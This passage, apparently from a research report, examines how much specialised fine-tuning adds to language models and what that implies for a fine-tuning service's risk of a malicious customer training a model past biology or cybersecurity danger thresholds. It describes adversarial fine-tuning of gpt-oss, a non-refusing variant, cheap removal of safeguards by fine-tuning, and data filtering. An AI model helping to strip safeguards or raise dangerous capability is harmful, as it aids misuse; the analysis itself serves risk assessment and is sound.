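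Cyber-Zero comes closest to that experiment. Zhuo and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of Qwen3, the next generation, on the same 9,464 simulated security sessions with the same settings. The table shows the percentage of exercises solved before and after this training.

| Size (billions of weights) | Qwen2.5, all 323 exercises | Qwen3, all 323 exercises | Qwen2.5, university level | Qwen3, university level |
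|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 10.8 → 16.8 | 13.3 → 23.2 | 2.0 → 4.2 | 1.6 → 6.3 |
| 14 | 14.9 → 25.7 | 20.1 → 29.1 | 3.1 → 7.3 | 2.6 → 9.9 |
| 32 | 23.2 → 27.9 | 22.0 → 33.4 | 4.7 → 9.9 | 4.7 → 13.5 |

Qwen3, the newer generation, gained more from the training than Qwen2.5. Across the three sizes, Qwen3 solved 98 more exercises after training, while Qwen2.5 solved 69 more. On the university exercises, the two generations started from almost the same scores, but Qwen3 gained about twice as much at the smallest size and 1.7 times as much at the others. Each model had only one attempt at each exercise, so chance may explain some of the difference. Even so, there is no sign in these results that better base models had less to gain.

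In *FineScope* (2025), by contrast, the gains were smaller for newer models. Its developers applied the same method to Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size and tested them on three kinds of school mathematics. The average gain over the same models trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, was 4.8 points for Qwen2, 4.3 for Qwen2.5 and 2.0 for Qwen3.

However, FineScope also prunes the models, removing part of each network, and their scores were very low. Even with the better training, Qwen3 scored only 17.3% on pre-algebra, whereas the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.9% on competition mathematics in Yang and colleagues' tests. FineScope may therefore mostly show how well each generation recovers from pruning, and a customer wouldn't normally start with a pruned model.

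Other comparisons across generations are looser. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) found that volunteers' fine-tuning produced the largest improvements, about 15%, over Llama 1 and Mistral 7B, and minimal improvements over Microsoft's newer Phi 3. But many more people may have tried to improve the popular models, and more attempts tend to produce a better best result.

In medicine, Med42's developers adapted Llama 2 and then Llama 3. Between versions, they changed some of the training data and moved from a raw model to a finished one, so any difference in gains could have several causes. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports consistent gains from one medical recipe on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Those two families came out within months of each other, so this is better evidence about model size than about progress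 over time.

### Do larger models gain less?

Size matters because frontier models are probably much larger than any of the models in these experiments. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes for translation and summarisation, and fitted a formula to the test loss (how badly a model predicts the right answer):

$$L(X,D)=\frac{A}{X^{\alpha}D^{\beta}}+E.$$

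$D$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $X$ is either the number of weights or the amount of pretraining data. $A$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are constants, and $A$ is unrelated to the adapted model's score. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model or dataset became.

Increasing the data from $D_1$ to $D_2$ removes the share $1-(D_1/D_2)^{\beta}$ of the loss above $E$, whatever the value of $X$. If $\beta$ were 0.1, for example, ten times the data would remove about 21% of this loss in both a small model and a large one. But the larger model has less of this loss, so the same share is a smaller absolute gain. A formula that added the effects of size and data, and so predicted equal absolute gains at every size, fitted the results less well.

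If test scores behaved in the same way, fine-tuning would add fewer points as base models improved but would still remove roughly the same share of errors. Codex and Code Llama fit that pattern, but one pair is very little evidence. The formula also can only compare smaller and larger amounts of fine-tuning. It can't describe a model with no fine-tuning, because the predicted loss becomes infinite when $D$ is zero.

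In a recent coding experiment, fine-tuning helped larger models less, measured either in percentage points gained or in the share of errors removed. *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization* (2026) tested whether models carried out a chosen change that makes a program faster. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of a coding model with 1.5 billion weights from 29% to 96%, removing 94% of its errors. It raised that of a 32-billion-weight version from 68% to 95%, removing 84%. A 32-billion-weight reasoning model went from 65% to 89%, removing 69% of its errors, but its programs ran no faster than before. The researchers think it had already achieved most of the possible speedup before fine-tuning.

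But the gain doesn't always fall with size. In Levi and colleagues' security tests, the smallest of three Qwen3 models gained the least, and Cyber-Zero's university results improved with size in both generations. Small models may lack the skills that the training builds on.

Some datasets may be too small for the model being fine-tuned. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) describes training models on about 3,000 medical dialogues to question patients before they see a doctor. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights then matched or beat GPT-4.1. The 72-billion version became slightly worse on one measure of diagnosis, and the researchers suspect it needed more examples.

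Security also has a case where the larger model seems to have gained little or nothing from specialised training. Yang and colleagues tested two models trained with Primus, a collection of security datasets. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.5 on root-cause mapping, 13 points above Llama 3.1 8B. The 70-billion-weight model scored 66.4, 2 points below the general Llama 3.3 70B. Yang and colleagues didn't test the base model that the 70-billion-weight model was trained from, so the true gain could be positive.

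These experiments don't show that fine-tuning generally improves models less over their own base than it used to. A decline is plausible for tasks that the newer base model already does well, as in the coding experiment. None of the models has more than 72 billion weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about frontier models.

### Why some gains have shrunk

Saturated tests are the simplest explanation for the narrower gains, but there must be other causes. If saturation were the only cause, the same two models would differ more on a harder test of the same subject. The medical results fit this. Average scores in Warner and colleagues' collection range from over 80% on the easiest medical tests to about 24% on MedXpertQA, where Vitabile and colleagues' small model gained 14 points. But biology training added only 1.2 points on OpenAI's genetics test, even though GPT-5.5 failed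 about 80% of the time on it.

General training data may already include most of what specialised training would add. *Aloe* (2024), which introduced the first of the Aloe medical models, gives this as the reason health models rarely beat their base models. The cleanest test would be to pretrain two small models, one with medical text and one without, and give both the same medical training. If the explanation is right, the model pretrained without medical text should gain much more.

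An easier test would compare results on public material with results on private or very recent material that the base model can't have seen. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's better results on private laboratory procedures offer some support for this idea, although OpenAI didn't design that evaluation to test it.

Heavy general post-training could also leave less for specialised fine-tuning to add. A team could test this by giving the same specialised training to the base and post-trained versions of one model. If the base version gains much more and both reach the same score, general post-training had already supplied most of the benefit. In medicine, general reasoning training does help a lot. In Warner and colleagues' ranking, the general Qwen3 14B had a win rate of 0.544, against 0.502 for MedGemma 27B.

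The Cyber-Zero results count against this explanation in security. Qwen3 gained more from fine-tuning than Qwen2.5, even though, according to Yang and colleagues, Qwen3's developers had given its larger models general reinforcement learning and trained the smaller ones to imitate them. General post-training may teach a model to reason without teaching it to work through a security exercise in a terminal. If so, it would make later training more useful.

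Finally, better prompts, tools and reasoning settings can raise the base model's score enough to erase the gain from fine-tuning. To test for this, researchers should give the base model the same advantages as the adapted one. Jeong and colleagues did this with prompts, and most of the apparent medical gains disappeared. Reasoning settings can matter even more. In Bartmann and colleagues' chemistry test, the larger gpt-oss model scored 26.5% at medium effort and 47.5% at high effort, a 21-point increase with no additional training.

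For the early medical models, the best-supported explanations for the narrowing gains are that the base models were poorly prompted and that the further training used text they had probably already seen. In programming, OpenAI's general models had clearly already had much of the relevant training. Saturation matters mainly for old tests such as MedQA.

### Where training still adds a lot

Recent gains are often large when the task is unusual or the data is hard to find. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) tested models on reviewing prescriptions for errors, as hospital pharmacists do. After LoRA training, Qwen3 32B scored nearly 30% higher than the original model on short-answer questions and came first overall. It also scored 17% higher than a version with only the thinking mode changed, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

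The general models in these comparisons were often a little old. The strongest one named in the prescription study is a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025, seven months before the paper. GPT-4.1 was about as old when the patient-questioning study appeared. This weakens the claims to have beaten the best general models but doesn't affect the gains over Qwen.

A gain on an unusual task can also be very narrow. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared Qwen3 1.7B with a version tuned for research on ageing. The tuned model did better on multiple-choice questions based on a US health survey, but worse on general knowledge and especially on school mathematics. It had trained on questions in the same format from other years of the survey. The researchers warn that the improvement doesn't show wider knowledge of the field. In chemistry, ether0's results show much the same pattern.

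If fine-tuning makes a model worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic, that matters less to a malicious customer who needs help with one step of an attack than to a hospital. But most of these gains came from training data that closely matched the test, and an attacker is unlikely to have such data.

### How long does a lead last?

The cases with known dates suggest that a specialised model's lead over the best general model usually lasts between a few weeks and six months. GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026, and the general GPT-5.4 passed it on SWE-Bench Pro in March, though not on Terminal-Bench. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came out in June, and by the end of October GPT-6 Astra's weights had scored 17 to 21 points higher on OpenAI's research tests. Med-PaLM 2 lost its lead within the year. Meditron never led the frontier, and even among open-weight models, the much smaller Llama 3 8B came out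 and outranked it only about five months later.

OpenAI's biology figures allow a rough estimate of how much general progress the training was worth. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April, and the card for GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, appeared 190 days later. In medicinal chemistry, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 20.7 points above GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which had itself scored 2.4 above GPT-5.5. The general model had therefore improved by about 23 points. At a steady pace, the 2.4 points from biology training were worth

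$$190\times\frac{2.4}{20.7+2.4}\approx 20\text{ days}$$

of general progress. The same calculation gives about 10 days for genetics and 40 for the working scientists' tasks. These are very rough figures, because the October tests weren't the same as those in June. They also assume that the company itself did the training, on ordinary research data.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, gives a broader measure of the pace. Epoch's figures from September 2026 show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If fine-tuning made a frontier model as good in its field as a general model 5 points higher on the index, the lead would last about four months at that pace. In practice, progress comes in steps, so a lead can end on the day of a major release.

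The index can't show how fast general models are improving in a single field. Yang and colleagues tested both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months apart in 2025. GPT-5 scored higher on threat intelligence questions (81.9, up from 76.0), about the same on root-cause mapping (around 73), and lower on recognising attack techniques (57.8, down from 69.6), although that last test has only 60 items. A specialised model for root-cause mapping could have kept its lead over OpenAI's models over those months while the index rose. The same could happen in any field that developers of general models neglect or deliberately leave out of training.

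## What do legitimate results say about dangerous fine-tuning?

A company that sells fine-tuning could use the published results of specialised models to argue that its own model is safe to offer. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers of specialised models are skilled, have money and want the largest gain they can get.
2. Their scores show how much they gained over their base models.
3. A malicious customer would gain no more than they did.
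4. If the company's model is further below a danger threshold than the largest of those gains, no customer can train it past the threshold.

OpenAI has used a simpler version of this reasoning. It relied on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 instead of testing whether GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could speed up AI research, because the extra training data was about biology and unrelated to that ability. This shortcut is sensible when the company chose the data itself. When a customer chooses the data, the company has to show that even the most harmful choice wouldn't add enough capability to make the model dangerous.

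### Are legitimate developers the best case?

OpenAI, Google and Cursor have the skill and the money, but many of the published results come from much smaller teams, and those results can't show the most that a richer team could achieve. Vitabile and colleagues used about 30,000 GPU-hours for all their work on small medical models. At $5 an hour, that is $150,000, less than a sixth of the $1 million budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their hypothetical attacker.

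Legitimate developers also have to protect abilities an attacker doesn't need. Baichuan mixed a lot of general and mathematical text into its medical training so that its model wouldn't get worse at everything else. Cursor rewarded Composer 2 partly for finishing easy tasks quickly. An attacker who needs help with a single task can accept slower answers and worse performance on other tasks.

The published gains also vary too much for the company to rely on one number. In the fairest medical comparisons, training on papers added almost nothing, while a small Qwen model gained 42 points on a faulty programming test. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is the closest case for a company with a frontier model. It gained between 1 and 9 points on seven of OpenAI's ten biology tests and scored slightly lower on the other three. But this is a single case, and OpenAI ran the tests itself.

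### Why dangerous gains could be smaller

Programming and medicine are unusually good subjects for fine-tuning because both have huge amounts of public text. Material on dangerous skills is scarcer, partly because governments and scientists keep some of it private. Biological procedures are also slow and expensive to check.

Many of the largest gains also came on tests that closely resembled the training material, as with Cisco's security model. An attacker without such well-matched material may get a model that is good only at answering questions like those it was trained on.

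Legitimate teams can also call on specialists. Wallace and colleagues note that even preparing some of their biology training material probably took more expertise than a novice has. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns help for novices, few of whom could do this training themselves.

However, an expert could train a model and pass it on to novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors can fine-tune open-weight models for harmful uses, and notes that companies have more control over closed models and can monitor them. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps part of that advantage, because the tuned copy stays on its computers.

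### Why dangerous gains could be larger

Medical training added little to Llama 2 partly because its pretraining data probably already included many of the same papers. Material on dangerous subjects may be missing from a model's pretraining data, because some developers remove hazardous text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such filtering greatly reduced models' scores on a stand-in test for knowledge of biological threats. The models scored no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank prompts, but they kept their general knowledge. A customer who had the missing material could add much more to such a model by fine-tuning it than medical training added to Llama 2.

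Adding missing knowledge takes more work than recovering knowledge that later safety training has suppressed. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo many safeguards at negligible cost, whereas undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation. This offers limited reassurance because the starting cost is so low. If undoing an ordinary safeguard cost $10 (an invented figure) and undoing data filtering cost a thousand times as much, the attacker would spend $10,000, or 1% of the $1 million budget.

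Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, studied this by withholding medical knowledge from models. They removed medical text from the pretraining data and, for some models, also used training that suppressed medical knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on PubMed text until the models could predict medical writing as well as an ordinary model. At 1 billion weights, the model with suppression training needed more than 20 times as much of this text as the model with filtering alone. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about frontier models, and predicting medical text isn't the same as practising medicine. Still, the experiment suggests that withholding knowledge makes it harder, but not impossible, to add later.

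Legitimate developers also tend to avoid training models on the most dangerous subjects. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 didn't improve at virology, but OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it on virology. There are therefore very few published examples of the training that a company most needs to know about.

Evo 2, a genome model, is a partial exception. Its developers excluded hazardous data from its training, and later fine-tuning improved some of its dual-use abilities, which can serve both research and harm. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering. So the result doesn't show how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning supplied.

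Most of the published gains also come from small models, and larger ones sometimes gain more, as they did on Cyber-Zero's university-level exercises. A frontier model might gain even more from difficult material.

Finally, an average score can hide an improvement in the one skill that was holding an attacker back. Suppose a task has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. The table uses invented success rates.

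| | Each of the four easier steps | Hardest step | Average of the five | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 74% | 6.6% |
| Training helps with the easier steps | 100% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| Training helps with the hardest step | 90% | 50% | 82% | 32.8% |

Both kinds of training add 8 points to the average, but success on the whole task is more than three times as likely after training that improves the hardest step as after training that improves the easier ones. OpenAI gives a similar reason for one of its protein tests, saying that errors build up over a series of experiments, so a single step with a low success rate can hold back a whole project.

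### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues tested dangerous fine-tuning directly instead of inferring its effects from legitimate results. They trained gpt-oss to score as high as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods. They also tested a version that didn't refuse, because further training can stop a model from refusing with little loss of ability.

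| Tests | Result after the training | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | substantial improvement overall, partly from fewer refusals and better browsing | one point higher on one test, lower on the others |
| Four outside biology tests, run with SecureBio | about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with browsing | about the same on average |
| Professional security exercises | slight improvement, within the margin of error | lower |
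| Attacks on simulated networks | no successes without hints | also none without hints |

Since o3 was below OpenAI's High threshold, these results supported the decision to release gpt-oss. But the trained model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, so the margin in biology seems smaller than OpenAI's own tests suggest. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although part of its training targeted that weakness.

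The model failed at cybersecurity tasks mostly because of problems with general agent work. It managed its time badly, had trouble using its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. The researchers weren't surprised that security training added little, because the model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent. They also tried worked examples and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none of these added more than four points.

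Repeated attempts could still make a weak model useful. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-funded attacker might manage that many in a private test environment, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

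The study also gives mixed evidence on whether filtering pretraining data leaves more for later training to add. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore get no quick benefit from more pretraining on biology.

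Yet they also list the lack of further pretraining as a limitation, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Both points are reasonable. Halving a large collection of ordinary biology text may remove very few facts entirely, since most appear many times, but filtering out hazardous documents could leave gaps in a model's knowledge.

The result is also less reliable as an upper limit for several other reasons. The training sets were fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill, and the tools were simple. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and some had confidence intervals several points wide. The researchers also didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, so they may have underestimated what those models could do.

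No developer appears to have published a study of the same design in 2026. OpenAI tested a much stronger model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but had trained it for beneficial research. Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning was adversarial, but they used tiny models and studied ordinary medicine. The most direct published attempt to find an upper limit therefore still concerns an open-weight model from 2025.

### How large a margin is enough?

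In an invented example, a company's model scores 60 on a test, without refusals, and the company treats 70 as the danger threshold. The company expects fine-tuning to add 5 points on average, based on published results. If it looks only at this average, it will predict a score of 65 and conclude that the model is safe to offer.

But the gain is uncertain. Suppose that it follows a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 4 points, so that 95% of gains lie between about −3 and 13. A customer crosses the threshold by gaining more than 10 points, and the chance of this is

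$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{10-5}{4}\right)\approx 11\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

The starting score is uncertain too, because the company's testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. If this adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$, and the chance of crossing rises to about 16%. The company would need a margin of about 17 points, instead of 10, to bring that chance down to 1%.

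Three points may be too small an allowance for this error. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on tasks in which a model acts as an agent. On some of these tasks, how testers drew out a model's ability mattered much more than which version of the model they used.

The number of customers also matters. If ten determined customers each had an independent 11% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 69%. In practice, their chances wouldn't be fully independent. If the company is uncertain mainly because it doesn't know how well its model responds to training, the customers are likely to succeed or fail together, and the figure would be closer to 11%.

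The largest credible gain is therefore a better guide than the average. The company has to worry about the most successful malicious customer, however many others fail. In the example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain of 9.2 points on unpublished laboratory procedures would use up nearly the whole margin, and Qwen3 32B's gain of 11.4 points in the Cyber-Zero experiments would exceed it.

The company doesn't have to assume the largest published gain, though. The 42-point gain in programming came from a small model that had probably had little practice as an agent, so a frontier model is unlikely to gain as much from the same training. A company can reasonably set a result aside for a reason like this, but not just because the result is far from the average.

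Real danger thresholds are also harder to apply than a score of 70. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High threshold in biology by comparing a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date stops the threshold from rising as public tools improve. But someone still has to decide which test score amounts to meaningful help, and an error in that score could be larger than the whole gain from fine-tuning.

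### Stronger general models leave less room

Specialised models have lost most of their leads over general ones, but a company can't judge from the size of those leads how close a customer could get to a danger threshold. If the threshold is $T$ and the base model scores $B$, the customer needs a gain of $T-B$. As general models improve, $B$ rises and the necessary gain shrinks.

Suppose the threshold is 80 (the numbers are again invented). One year, the best general model scores 50 and a version fine-tuned from it scores 62. Two years later, the best general model scores 78 and its fine-tuned version scores 79. The specialised model's lead has shrunk from 12 points to 1, but the specialised model is now 1 point below the threshold instead of 18. A customer who starts from the newer general model needs to gain 2 points to reach the threshold, compared with 30 before.

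In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By June 2026, it was treating both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology, so it can no longer argue that a customer who fine-tunes these models will stay below High. The remaining question is whether fine-tuning could raise them to "Critical", which in biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

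In cybersecurity, a general model has come close to OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, without any customer's help. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. In September, the company formally named Astra its first model at that level.

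A company whose model is capable enough to be dangerous has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI gives only approved organisations access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, monitors how they use it and can withdraw access. These controls can reduce the risk of misuse, but they are much less useful if someone else releases the weights of a similar model.

### What the EU Code and company frameworks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mentions fine-tuning as a way both to test a model and to attack its safeguards. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

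| Part of the Code | What a signatory agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Appendix 3.2, on elicitation | use the best available methods, such as fine-tuning, to bring out a model's abilities, and at least match what relevant malicious actors could do |
| Measure 5.1 and Appendix 3.3, on safeguards | make safeguards sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, and test them |
| Measure 4.1, on acceptable risk | leave a safety margin that takes account of abilities the tests missed and later improvements |
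| Measure 7.6, on updates | revise the model's risk report if changes such as further training materially undermine the case that its risks are acceptable |

The requirement to match malicious actors is the most important one for a fine-tuning service. If a malicious customer could train the model, testing with prompts and tools alone wouldn't show what that customer could achieve. The requirement therefore probably means that the company must do its own fine-tuning, at least as well as such a customer could. Wallace and colleagues' study comes close to this.

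The Code says the safety margin should be appropriate to the risk, but not how large it must be. It also tells companies to gather evidence from outside the model, such as research papers and market analysis. The published gains of legitimate models could therefore help a company choose its margin, but they wouldn't replace tests of its own model.

A company that deliberately changes its own model must update its risk report before offering the new version. Opening a fine-tuning service for an existing model would probably need similar attention, because the Code lists the way a company distributes its model as a possible source of risk. But the Code doesn't specify whether each customer's private tuned copy needs its own assessment.

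In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that fine-tuning for a particular field might better bring out a model's abilities. In the 2025 version, OpenAI instead promises to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities. It also treats the result of any single attempt to bring them out as a lower bound, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

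Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the new version overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. A company that treats its test results as a lower bound but doesn't test fine-tuned versions has little evidence of how far a customer could exceed that bound by fine-tuning.

OpenAI (2026) has since published a *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. The *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation, but by August OpenAI was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety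 case for a fine-tuning service would need to estimate the most capability a customer could add through fine-tuning.

Other companies' practices are hard to judge from what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, with the Code's rules on elicitation. One entry lists flexible token limits in security tests and results from five attempts in tests related to weapons. These methods give a model more chances to use the abilities it already has, but they can't show what it would learn from a customer's data.

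*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded how well companies explain their allowance for improvements after training, such as better tools and further fine-tuning. One framework, which scored 25%, mentioned a "safety buffer" and said the company might test more often if progress made the buffer too small. The reviewers wanted to know which improvements the company had tried and how it had forecast the rest, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the buffer is large enough.
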